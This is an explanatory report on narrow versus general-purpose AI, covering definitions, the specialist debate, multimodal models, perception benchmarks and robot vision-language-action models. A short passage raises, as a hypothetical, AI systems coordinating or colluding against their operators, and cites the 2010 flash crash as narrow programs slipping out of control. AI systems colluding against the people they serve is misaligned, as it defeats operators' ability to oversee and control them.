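# Narrow AI in robotics, language and perception, and whether separate AI systems could coordinate over the internet

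## What does it mean to call an AI system narrow?

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that can work only within the one task or domain it was built or trained for. A chess program is the usual example, and the software that ranks web search results is another. For most of the field's history, nearly every AI system in practical use was narrow. Separate programs translated sentences, recognised objects in photographs and guided robots. More recently, companies have released general-purpose models, each of which can handle many kinds of task, and the best-known AI products now run on them.

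Whether an AI system is narrow matters in arguments about safety. Some writers find specialisation reassuring because translation software cannot operate a robot arm and the arm's controller cannot read a contract, so neither looks like a rival to the people in charge of it. The usual reply is that specialised systems on a network could combine their abilities, or even act together against those people. Both positions treat several questions as one, and the meanings of their terms have changed over time.

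### Narrow, general-purpose and general

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines narrow AI as a model or system for "only one specific task or a few very similar tasks". Its glossary defines general-purpose AI as able to perform a variety of tasks across domains. The report also distinguishes a model, which is the trained program itself, from a system, which is one or more models plus whatever makes them usable, such as a chat window. A general-purpose model, then, is a single trained model that handles many kinds of task, usually across text, images and code.

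"Narrow" and "general" describe the range of tasks an AI system can attempt, not how well it does them. A chess program can beat every human player and still be narrow, and a general-purpose model can be bad at many of the tasks it attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current general-purpose systems "jagged" because they do well on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks.

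The border between narrow and general AI is blurry in places. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's software for predicting protein shapes, appears as an example of narrow AI in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building AGI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a later version, AlphaFold 3, under general-purpose AI because biologists can adapt such models to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. The two sources differ because the essay's classification is based on the number of domains a system covers, while the report's is based on the number of tasks. AlphaFold is narrow by the definition at the start of this section, since adapting it to other tasks in biology won't enable it to translate a letter.

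*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) proposes a more radical definition, based on how much a system relies on people to adapt it. The textbook definition no longer fits modern language models, which translate, summarise, answer questions and write code. Under the paper's definition, a model that people must re-prompt, fine-tune or retrain whenever its setting changes in a way that matters is narrow however many tasks it covers, and a system that needs a hundred human interventions per deployment is narrower than one that needs ten. This is a sensible way to measure independence, but people find specialised systems reassuring because those systems are unable to do other things. A limit that a user can remove by typing a different instruction offers very little of that reassurance.

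An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions towards a goal as well as answer questions. The model is given a goal and proposes an action, such as a web search or a command to a computer. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative models by their ability to act and directly affect their surroundings and the systems they connect to.

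An instance is one running copy of a model. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, and an operator can load that file on many machines at once, with each copy working on its own task. A thousand instances of one model all have identical training. If they coordinate, that is much weaker evidence about AI systems in general than coordination among models from different companies, or among specialist systems that share no training.

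Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means an AI system that can do the range of tasks people can routinely do, but the term has no agreed definition. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort the competing definitions by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. They also sort them by scope, which ranges from anything at all to the important things humans can do. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, defines it as the ability to do nearly any cognitive task that humans can do, which seems to exclude physical tasks such as walking and plumbing.

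Goldfeder and colleagues think all these definitions rest on a mistake, because humans are specialists too. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, who plays far worse than an ordinary modern chess program. Evolution fitted people to the tasks that mattered for survival, and people do not notice the tasks they cannot do. Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. The reply is that no real brain has enough of any of these. This report does not need to settle the dispute, because the range of things people routinely do is a usable standard whether or not we call it "general".

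### What the older specialists did

*AI Evaluation* (2014), a survey of how researchers test AI systems, describes the field shortly before general-purpose models. It lists successes in computer vision, speech recognition, machine translation, robotic navigation and a dozen other areas, and treats most of them as specific problems. The systems usually had a lot of task-specific programming and knowledge built in. A Mars rover and a driverless car might share some techniques, but each had a highly specialised navigation system.

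A French-to-English translator of that period, for example, learned from a large stock of French sentences paired with their English versions, and it could only turn French text into English. Given a French question about the boiling point of water, it returned the same question in English. It didn't answer the question, because nothing in the training pairs linked a question to its answer. Given German, it produced nonsense or returned the text unchanged, and it couldn't accept a photograph as input.

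An image classifier had the opposite interface. It took in a grid of pixels and chose among a fixed list of categories, say a thousand kinds of object. Training adjusted the strengths of the connections in a layered network until the early layers responded to edges and simple shapes and the later ones to combinations of these, such as faces. At the end the network computed a score z for every category, and a standard formula turned the scores into probabilities:

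p(category k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

The K probabilities always add up to one. That is convenient for sorting photographs of dogs by breed, but it means that a classifier given a picture of a teapot still divides all the probability among the breeds. It cannot output "none of these" unless its designers added that category.

A programmed factory arm often involved no learning. A technician moved it to each position in a job, the controller stored the positions, and the arm repeated them all day with great accuracy. It could do only that job, and only with the parts exactly where they had been during programming. If the tray was moved a few centimetres, the gripper missed the parts, because the program used no camera input and had no instructions for handling a misplaced tray.

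A narrow AI system could fail at a new task in two ways. Its inputs and outputs might not fit the task, as when a text translator is given a photograph. Or the input might have the right form but differ from anything in the training data, which the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an out-of-distribution failure. This second kind is harder to notice, because an image classifier trained without pictures of teapots might label one a terrier, and that label would look the same as a correct one.

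### "Weak" AI is about minds

Many writers treat "weak AI" as another name for narrow AI, and *Keep the Future Human* lists it as a related term. The phrase originally had a different meaning. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used it for the modest view that a computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind that lets researchers state and test their hypotheses more precisely. He used "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program is a mind and literally understands things.

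Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, argued against the strong view with a thought experiment. A man who reads no Chinese sits in a locked room and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols to others. The rules are so good that his written answers pass for a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

Whether a system counts as strong AI in Searle's sense doesn't depend on how many kinds of task it can do. The software he discussed, by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, answered questions about simple stories, such as one about a man who orders a hamburger and storms out without paying. It was very narrow, but the claim that it understood the stories was still a strong-AI claim. A general-purpose model might do every job in an office and have no mind at all. One of Searle's critics replied that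 the room as a whole understands Chinese even if the man does not, which resembles the idea that connected machines could have abilities none of them has alone. But Searle and his critics were arguing about understanding, and they could agree on every fact about the room's output and still disagree about that. Whether connected systems complete a task, by contrast, can be tested.

### The specialist claim, 2016 to 2020

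In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in February 2017, the computer scientist Alan Bundy disputes the fear that machines will surpass human intelligence and then pull far ahead of it. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions rather than a single scale along which machines advance. In his view, AI systems have expertise that is "very high in very narrow areas" and none elsewhere.

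Bundy offered four examples of narrow systems. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 (Bundy gives 1996) but could not move the pieces on a physical board. Boss, the self-driving car that won a United States government competition in 2007, could only drive. IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Each system excelled at its own task but could not do the others'. Bundy did see a danger in people crediting such machines with more sense than they have. He cited a diagnosis program faced with a disease outside its range, and missile-warning systems that reacted to a moonrise and a flock of geese.

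Luciano Floridi (2016) had made a similar argument in the *Financial Times* in January of that year. He called Musk's fears mistaken and described Deep Blue and Watson as versions of Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, subject to that model's limits. Don Howard, of the University of Notre Dame, argued on economic grounds that future systems would still be tailored to particular tasks, because the market demands AI for specific domains and universal AI has no cost advantage. In a research brief from MIT, Malone, Rus and Laubacher (2020) thought human-level AI was at least many decades away.

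In the widely shared article *Preventing an AI Apocalypse*, Baum (2018) wrote that narrow AI works in no more than a few domains at once and therefore "remains under human control", even where it beats people at particular tasks. Baum added that most AI was narrow, and that even AlphaZero, which had mastered chess, Go and shogi, had shown its ability only on highly structured board games. Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, made this concession about narrow AI while warning about AGI, and put the odds of a catastrophe from AGI this century as high as one in a hundred or even one in ten. The World Economic Forum carried the article under a headline about preparing for the worst. Baum gave no argument for why being narrow would keep an AI system under human control.

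These are historical documents. Bundy was right about his four machines, but they are a poor sample of what exists now. Howard's forecast has turned out to be the least accurate, because companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure to train and run AI, much of it for general-purpose systems. Goldfeder and colleagues make a current version of his argument, saying that with finite resources a system that concentrates on fewer tasks should beat one that spreads itself over many. They rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no single learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem averages over all conceivable problems, and the tasks people care about have a lot in common, so it doesn't show how well one model can do across those tasks. Their argument is also advice about what to build, whereas Bundy was describing what existed.

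### The reply, and four separate questions

In a published letter responding to Bundy's viewpoint, Myriam Abramson, a reader in Virginia, objected that four famous programs did not represent the whole field. She added that one could imagine general intelligence arising throughout communication networks, computer interfaces and tens of millions of connected devices. Bundy replied that she was doing exactly what he had warned against, extrapolating from spectacular success in a narrow area to success everywhere.

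It is hard to say whether Abramson or Bundy was right. Abramson named no mechanism by which a camera, a speaker and a search engine would together form a general intellect. Bundy's answer defends the claim that each system is narrow, but she had asked about many of them together. Bundy had touched on that in the original article. He wrote that one could build a "Big Switch" that sends each task to the right specialist, but that researchers generally thought this inadequate because it would not integrate different mental processes as people do. He also expected automation to arrive as a coalition of narrow systems, with humans orchestrating it and stepping in when a system met a task it could not handle. He relied on those humans for safety, and did not consider an orchestrator (the component that splits up a task, hands out the parts and combines the results) that was itself software. K.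 Eric Drexler later developed a model in which general ability comes as a collection of AI services.

The suggestion that machines might gang up goes further than anything in Abramson's letter. Pulling the claims apart leaves four questions:

1. How specialised are AI systems now? Models that take in text and images together, and models that control robots, did not figure among Bundy's examples.
2. Does connecting systems add ability? It need not. Wire the old translator to the old factory arm and the arm is no more capable than before, because neither part can turn a sentence into a movement.
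3. Do connected systems coordinate when nobody has told them to? Coordination means that systems adjust what they do to one another so as to reach a joint result. A production line of programs does this because an engineer arranged it, which is no evidence that the programs would do it unprompted.
4. Would they coordinate against their operators? The word for this is collusion: coordination that serves the systems' own tasks or goals against the intentions or interests of other people, such as operators or customers.

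Answering yes to one of these questions does not mean answering yes to the next. A team of general-purpose agents might add a great deal of ability and still stay entirely within its instructions. Narrow programs can also get out of control together without any general intelligence or plan to harm anyone. Bundy gave the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when financial markets collapsed within minutes, which he blamed on a system run by secret, competing and very fast autonomous agents. Each of those trading programs was as narrow as Deep Blue, but it would have been odd to say that they remained under human control during those minutes.

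## Are language and perception still separate specialisms?

General-purpose models now handle both text and images, whereas the translation programs of the 2010s handled only text and the image classifiers only images. One model can take in a contract, a photograph and a screenshot together and answer questions about all three. These models are less reliable with images than with language, though, and many single-purpose vision and speech programs are still in use.

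### From a chain of programs to one sequence

An older application that described photographs aloud needed several programs in sequence. An object detector took in the pixels and output a list such as "dog, 0.94; sofa, 0.88". A second program fitted those labels into a sentence, and a speech synthesiser read it out. Engineers built each program separately, and the second program received only the list of labels from the first. If the dog was a picture on a cushion, and the detector had no category for that, no later program could correct the mistake. Errors also accumulated. If three programs each handle 90% of cases correctly and their errors are independent, the chain handles about 73% correctly (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

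A multimodal model, meaning one that handles more than one kind of input, replaces most of this chain with a single network. Companies rarely publish the designs of their largest models, but many published designs follow the same steps:

1. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token in a table to get a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long).
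2. Software cuts the image into small squares, or patches. An image 224 pixels on each side, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch amounts to 768 numbers, because every pixel has a value for red, green and blue.
3. An encoder, which is a network trained on images, turns each patch into a vector. It mixes in the patch's position and information from the other patches, so brown fur beside an ear gets a different vector from brown fur on a coat.
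4. A small connecting layer converts these vectors to the length that the language model uses.
5. The 196 image vectors join the text vectors in one sequence, and the language model uses the whole sequence to predict the next token of its answer.

In the fifth step, information moves between positions in the sequence through an operation known as attention. For each position i the network computes a query vector q_i, and for each position j a key k_j and a value v_j. The weight that position i gives to position j is

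w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where d is the length of the key vectors and the sum runs over every position that i can draw on. The new vector at position i is the weighted sum of the values, Σ_j w_ij v_j. This is the formula that gave the old classifier its probabilities, applied to positions instead of categories. Nothing in it depends on whether a vector began as a word or as part of a picture. If a user uploads a picture of a dog and types "What colour is the collar?", the vector for "collar" can take most of its new content from the patches around the dog's neck.

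Developers make the two kinds of vector fit together by training the network on captioned pictures, and later on questions about pictures. They train some newer models on text and images together from the start. Short slices of a sound recording can enter the sequence in the same way, and vision-language-action models extend the method to robot movements.

In many of these designs the encoder began as a separate vision network, so the model still contains a kind of specialist. But the encoder passes on 196 long vectors, whereas the old detector passed on two labels, and further training can adjust the encoder and the language model together.

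### What one model can do in late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement of September 2026, lists results for a single model across very different kinds of work. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model completes programming jobs by typing commands. OSWorld 2.0 tests a model on tasks in ordinary desktop software. On the tasks that work offline, Astra scored 72.6% with partial credit and took roughly 40 minutes per task.

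Of these, computer use bears most directly on the old division between language and perception, because the model has to understand a written request, find the right button on a screen, click it and check what changed. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating items on screenshots, Astra scored 92.7%, against 76.9% for OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The gain was larger for reading printed sheet music for string quartets, a job for which researchers have built dedicated software. On a scale where 1 is a perfect transcription, Astra scored 0.84 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.19.

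OpenAI ran many of these tests itself and reports the best score across effort settings. Astra wasn't ahead on every test. With tools, it scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

ARC-AGI-3 is an outside test of visual puzzle-solving, made up of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's announcement gives Astra a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both that score and one of 62.7%. The 37-percentage-point difference comes from the harness, the software that runs the model and controls what it carries from one step to the next. With the standard harness, which produced the lower score, Astra kept only the notes it had chosen to write down. The other harness preserved its reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations.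 A high score also doesn't prove that a model perceives images well, because software can write out a grid of coloured squares as a grid of numbers.

### A score for breadth

A company's list of results is a poor measure of breadth, because the company chooses which results to include. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of abilities fixed in advance. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it takes the abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Each of the ten abilities is worth ten points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

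| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 scored above zero on six abilities and GPT-5 on nine. A third of the 30-point rise came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 had no points. GPT-5 earned all four points for speech recognition but none for visual reasoning, which covers tasks such as rotating a shape in the mind or working out which flat pattern folds into a cube.

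Both models are now old, but on 19 August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only these two. Astra would presumably do better in several rows, though its score for long-term memory storage is harder to predict. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to compensate for a weakness, for example by rereading a huge amount of text because it cannot retain what it learned yesterday. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes and search its earlier work. This is probably a contortion by their standard, but that may not matter to a user who only wants the model to remember why last week's fix failed.

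The total can also mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reanalyses the same two profiles so that weak areas count for more. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, a single zero makes the result zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero.

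Another assessment, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), credits the ten-ability definition with preventing a system from passing on a few favourable subjects alone, but adds that it measures coverage across domains and does not require a system to carry its skills over to new conditions. This gap matters because the old image classifier's hidden failures came from unfamiliar pictures within its own domain. The ten abilities also leave out physical skills, so the scores don't show whether a model could run a robot.

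### Where perception still lags

The best recent evidence of uneven ability comes from pictures that people find easy. In *HumanSightBench*, published in November 2026, Su, Lin and colleagues collected 2,876 short questions about images. They kept a question only if it was clearly worded, had a single correct answer supported by visible evidence in the image, could not be answered from the text alone, and was answered correctly by three people independently. They then dropped the questions that models already answered reliably.

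Eight models each had three attempts at each of the remaining questions, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. Astra came first with 65.6%, ahead of Qwen-3.8-Max with 63.9%, and the weakest model scored 24.0%. Astra did well at noticing fine differences (83.4%) but solved only 27.5% of the counting questions, which was still the best counting result of the eight.

A model can score higher with three attempts at each question than with one. If the chance of a right answer on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one right answer in three independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)³. If every question were equally hard, Astra's score of 65.6% would correspond to a single-attempt accuracy of about 30%. If Astra always solved some questions and never solved the others, its single-attempt accuracy would be 65.6%. Its actual single-attempt accuracy is somewhere between these two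 figures.

Four leading models misread the misspelled word "cirto" in a picture's speech bubble as "Grito", Spanish for a shout, on every attempt. Another question was how many rings had the same colour as a marked one. The correct answer was 106, but Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 in three attempts. According to OpenAI, the same model helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 186, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

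Su and colleagues deliberately kept questions that models found hard, so these percentages are not error rates for everyday use. They also did not measure an average score for people. The human checkers could also zoom in on the original images, so people and models did not work under the same conditions.

*BabyVision* (January 2026) has 388 items in 22 groups, designed to need as little language as possible. Adults averaged 94.1, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7, below six-year-old children. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six visual abilities that children have by the age of six or seven, such as tracking and completing partial shapes. It found that making a model larger did not bring steady improvement, and concluded that current models lacked the basic perceptual abilities that general visual intelligence requires.

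That conclusion may not last. On HumanSightBench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28% of the line-tracing questions and Astra solved 84%. Counting scores also rose, from 10.7% to 27.5%. In late 2026, people still outperform models on easy pictures, but parts of the gap are closing quickly.

Nobody has settled why it exists. Training may be part of the explanation, since a caption like "a pile of coloured rings" gives the network no reason to track exactly how many there are. The "Grito" answers suggest that expectations from language can override what is on the page, and *BabyVision* likewise describes models as relying on language to make up for fragile vision. Su and colleagues say that their examples do not establish a cause.

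None of this makes language and perception separate specialisms again. A general-purpose model that miscounts rings can still search photographs for a face or a number plate, even if unreliably.

### The specialists that remain

People still use specialist software for several reasons, only some of which concern ability. Hendrycks and colleagues already gave GPT-5 full marks for speech recognition, but dedicated programs such as OpenAI's Whisper remain useful because they are small enough to run on a laptop, so a hospital can transcribe its recordings without sending them to another company.

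Image segmentation means marking which pixels belong to which object, such as a tumour on a scan. The task favours a specialist because the output needs a label for every pixel. A picture 1,000 pixels square has a million pixels, and a dedicated network labels them all in one pass. A language model that wrote one token per pixel would cost $50 per picture, at the $50 per million output tokens that OpenAI charges for Astra. It makes more sense for a general-purpose model to call a segmentation program or produce only a rough outline.

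AlphaFold is the clearest case of a specialised system that remains in use because of how well it performs. It predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence, and its designers built the network and chose the training data for that purpose. Goldfeder and colleagues use it as their main example of what specialising in one task can achieve. Training a language model on more text would not obviously help it match AlphaFold, because written descriptions contain very little information about the geometry of proteins.

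General-purpose models also cost more per call than small specialist ones. Suppose a company wants to sort a million photographs into ten categories, and each photograph takes 1,000 input tokens. At Astra's price of $10 per million input tokens, the job costs $10,000 before any output. A small classifier could do it on one rented graphics processor for a few dollars. Cheaper general-purpose models reduce the difference but don't remove it, which is one reason a network of cheap specialists appeals to some researchers.

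So the existence of a specialist system doesn't show that a general-purpose model can't do the same job. Segmentation and protein structure prediction best fit the old view of abilities as separate. Transcription and photo sorting mostly show that using a large model for simple, high-volume tasks is wasteful.

### Is "general" the right word?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast in December 2025. Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun then argued his case at length in the paper he co-wrote with Goldfeder and colleagues.

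The two men disagree less about existing systems than the exchange suggests. At Davos in January 2026, before Astra existed, Hassabis said that current AI was "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and both he and LeCun doubted that large language models were the way to get there (Fortune, 2026). Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, took a position in between. According to The Decoder, he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, but he thinks they still lack the ability to learn from experience and produce real breakthroughs.

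Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialisation reappears even inside models that look general. Training one network on many tasks can cause "negative transfer", where learning one task makes it worse at another. Some large models avoid this by sending each input to only part of their network, which Goldfeder and colleagues take as evidence that specialisation works. They say an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will not match a dedicated protein-structure model unless it specialises internally.

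That exception makes the claim hard to test. If a general-purpose model matched AlphaFold, they could always say that part of the model had specialised. The exception also makes the claim much less relevant to safety, since a model with specialised parts can still do all of its tasks.

In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would judge a system by how quickly it acquires new skills rather than by a checklist of fixed abilities, so neither OpenAI's results nor a perfect score on the ten abilities would satisfy them. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to the evidence they want because the player has to learn each environment from scratch. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of its levels.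 But these levels are puzzles rather than useful work, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. No result would persuade them to call a system "general", since they don't apply the word even to humans.

Hassabis has asked for consistency, complaining that models are very strong at some things and surprisingly weak at others. His colleagues at Google DeepMind have come closest to a test of this. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties, using their own scheme. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* describes testing a system on tasks it cannot have seen in training, giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, and finding where the system falls in the range of human scores for each ability.

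HumanSightBench does not meet that standard, because it has no such sample and leaves out the questions that models found easy. If Astra also had trouble counting when tested with Google's procedure, that would be evidence against calling the model general in Hassabis's sense. LeCun and his co-authors would care more about how quickly the model could learn to count.

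## Are robots still specialists?

Most robots at work still do one kind of job, but the newest AI models for controlling robots can do many. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements, so a robot using one can find a tray that someone has moved, unlike an older factory arm. Companies have demonstrated robots using these models to fold laundry, make espresso and tidy kitchens that were not in the training data. The models are much less reliable when the task or surroundings are unfamiliar.

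### From an instruction to a movement

The American start-up Physical Intelligence announced a vision-language-action model called π0.7 in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a network of about five billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Four billion of them come from Gemma 3, a Google model that already handled text and images. Another 860 million form the "action expert", a smaller network that outputs movements. The system runs in a loop:

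1. Cameras at the front of the robot and on its wrists photograph the scene. An encoder turns the pictures, along with up to six earlier frames from each camera, into vectors.
2. The prompt joins the same sequence. It gives the task ("peel vegetables"), the current step ("pick up the peeler") and the speed and quality required. The positions of the robot's joints go in as further vectors.
3. The Gemma part processes the sequence, and the action expert draws on the results through attention.
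4. The action expert outputs a "chunk" of 50 movement commands, which usually set target positions for the joints. A simple controller drives the motors towards each target.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands and then switches to a newer chunk, based on newer pictures. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands per second, so this happens every third or half of a second.

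The fourth step uses a method known as flow matching. The action expert starts with a chunk of random numbers, a, and adjusts it five times:

a ← a + (1/5) · v(a, o, C)

Here o is the camera images and joint positions, C is the prompt, and v is the network's output, the direction in which to shift the numbers. In training, the network receives recorded movements mixed with random noise and learns which direction leads back to the recording. The random start helps because there is often more than one good way to move. If half the recordings reach round the left of a mug and half round the right, a network that learned the average would knock the mug over. With flow matching, some random starts lead to the left route and others to the right.

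Many of the recordings come from people operating robots by remote control. Developers usually keep only the good ones, but Ai and colleagues also used clumsy attempts, failures and thousands of runs by earlier models. They labelled recordings with their length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, the prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. To test the labels, they trained one version of the model with labels and one without on each of four amounts of laundry data. Adding lower-quality recordings kept improving the versions trained with labels but could make the others worse.

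On some tasks the robot also uses an image generator, which draws what the scene should look like a few seconds later. The generator started as a model with 14 billion parameters, almost three times as many as π0.7 has. A third model can choose the next step and write it into the prompt. So a "generalist" robot may depend on three networks, each with its own job.

### Matching the specialists

Physical Intelligence had trained separate versions of an older model to make espresso, fold laundry and build boxes. These specialists improved through reinforcement learning, which means practising and strengthening whatever leads to success. Ai and colleagues found that a single π0.7 model performed about as well as each specialist, and that it folded more laundry and built more boxes per hour.

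That is good evidence against the claim that every robot skill needs its own model. But π0.7's training data included attempts by the specialists it was compared with. When Ai and colleagues left out all recordings of earlier models' attempts, the resulting model did worse on every one of these tasks. One general model could replace the specialists, but it reached their level partly by training on their attempts.

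The shirt-folding test is more impressive because no specialist had done the job. Physical Intelligence had collected folding data mainly on small, light arms. It then tested π0.7 on a pair of UR5e arms, longer and heavier industrial machines for which the company had no laundry data. The model succeeded 80% of the time. Human operators of the small arms had often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms better.

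Ten human operators with an average of 375 hours of remote-control experience tried the same task. They had never folded a shirt with these arms either, and they succeeded 80.6% of the time. They completed a slightly larger share of the job than the robot did, 90.9% against 85.6%. The robot's result shows that the skill wasn't tied to one machine, as the old arm's program was. It doesn't show that the robot folds as well as a person using their hands, because the operators were making their first attempts through a remote-control system.

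### Was the air fryer new?

In Physical Intelligence's best-known demonstration, its model π0.7 had to put a sweet potato into an air fryer. It failed when given only the overall task, but succeeded when a person coached it through the steps with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The company then trained a second model on those instructions, and this second model could direct π0.7 about as well as the person had.

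The Decoder and Physical Intelligence disagree about whether the task was new. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the company found only two episodes in its own data in which a robot closed an air fryer, plus some footage from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. The DROID footage shows a robot arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside, which The Decoder considers very close to the sweet potato task. Physical Intelligence calls the episodes "quite different" from what its mobile robot did.

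Ai and colleagues concede that nobody can say for certain which tasks are unseen in a dataset this large. They add that the model may be "remixing" skills from other situations, which is what they mean by generalising. Whether the model is remixing skills or doing something new hardly matters to someone who wants a potato cooked, but it does affect predictions of what the robot will do with an appliance that resembles nothing in the data, which a successful demonstration with an air fryer can't show.

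One of their experiments helps a little. They removed the most varied 20% of the robot data from one version of the model and a random 20% from another, then tested both on short tasks for which they had collected no data. The version without the varied data did much worse, so variety mattered more than volume. That fits the idea that the model combines skills, but it also fits the less impressive explanation that varied data is more likely to contain something close to the test.

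π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, and 60–80% of the time on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot. X Square Robot, a Chinese company, claims a success rate of 55.1% for its own model on a broader set of 312 unseen tasks. The two results aren't comparable because each company chose its own tasks. These rates on unfamiliar tasks would have been remarkable for a robot of the 2010s, but they are still too low for a machine that handles dishes all day.

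### What breaks a robot model

Independent tests are less encouraging than company demonstrations. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 robot models through 8,000 pairs of simulated trials. Both trials in a pair began with identical actions, but something then changed in one of them, such as the target moving, the camera shifting or an obstacle appearing. Any difference in the results therefore came from the change and not from a worse start.

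Every model's success rate fell after a change, by between 11.0 and 25.7 percentage points. The best model, MolmoAct2, fell from 80.3% to 66.9%. It failed in 1,336 cases that it had solved without the change, and succeeded in 264 that it had failed. An older Physical Intelligence model, π0.5, fell from 79.7% to 65.7%. Changes to the position of objects and to the camera or its signal lowered success rates the most, while new lighting or decoration usually mattered less. Some individual changes caused much larger drops. Fast-WAM, for example, fell from 43.4% to 0.3% when its camera images became noisy.

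The gap remained at every setting when Zhang and colleagues varied how often the models received a new picture. Chunks alone therefore don't seem to explain it, even though a robot halfway through a chunk is acting on an old picture. The models often detected the change but still failed to adapt to it. A moved camera may be especially hard to handle because the same spot in the image now corresponds to a different place on the table.

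Simulation only approximates real physics, and tests on real robots take a lot of time. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, ran 2,331 real trials on three tasks, varying the object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint. They mainly wanted to reduce the work of testing, and choosing each trial for the information it would add typically saved 20–40% of that work. Summing up earlier benchmarks, they write that robot models are usually more sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the starting positions of objects than to lighting or background.

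Liao and colleagues also point out that published evaluations usually include fewer than 15 trials per task. If a robot succeeds in 12 of 15 trials, its measured success rate is 80%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 93%. Many of the differences between rival robot models could therefore be due to chance.

A robot can often learn a new task after failing at it. Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, found that pretrained models failed many new tasks outright. They gave a model a single demonstration, after which it could attempt the task clumsily, in some cases succeeding less than 5% of the time. They then froze the large model and trained a small network to correct its movements through practice. On a real two-armed robot, about six hours of practice improved the results. This takes much less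 effort than programming a robot from scratch, but the added network is specialized for that one task.

### The robots that companies actually use

Amazon has more robots than any other company, and most of its named systems have one main job. FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers* describes several. Proteus moves heavy carts. Cardinal is an arm that picks packages from a pile, reads their labels and packs them into carts. STARK lifts full containers off conveyors, and Vulcan handles items on the highest and lowest shelves. One warehouse in Louisiana uses eight different robotic systems.

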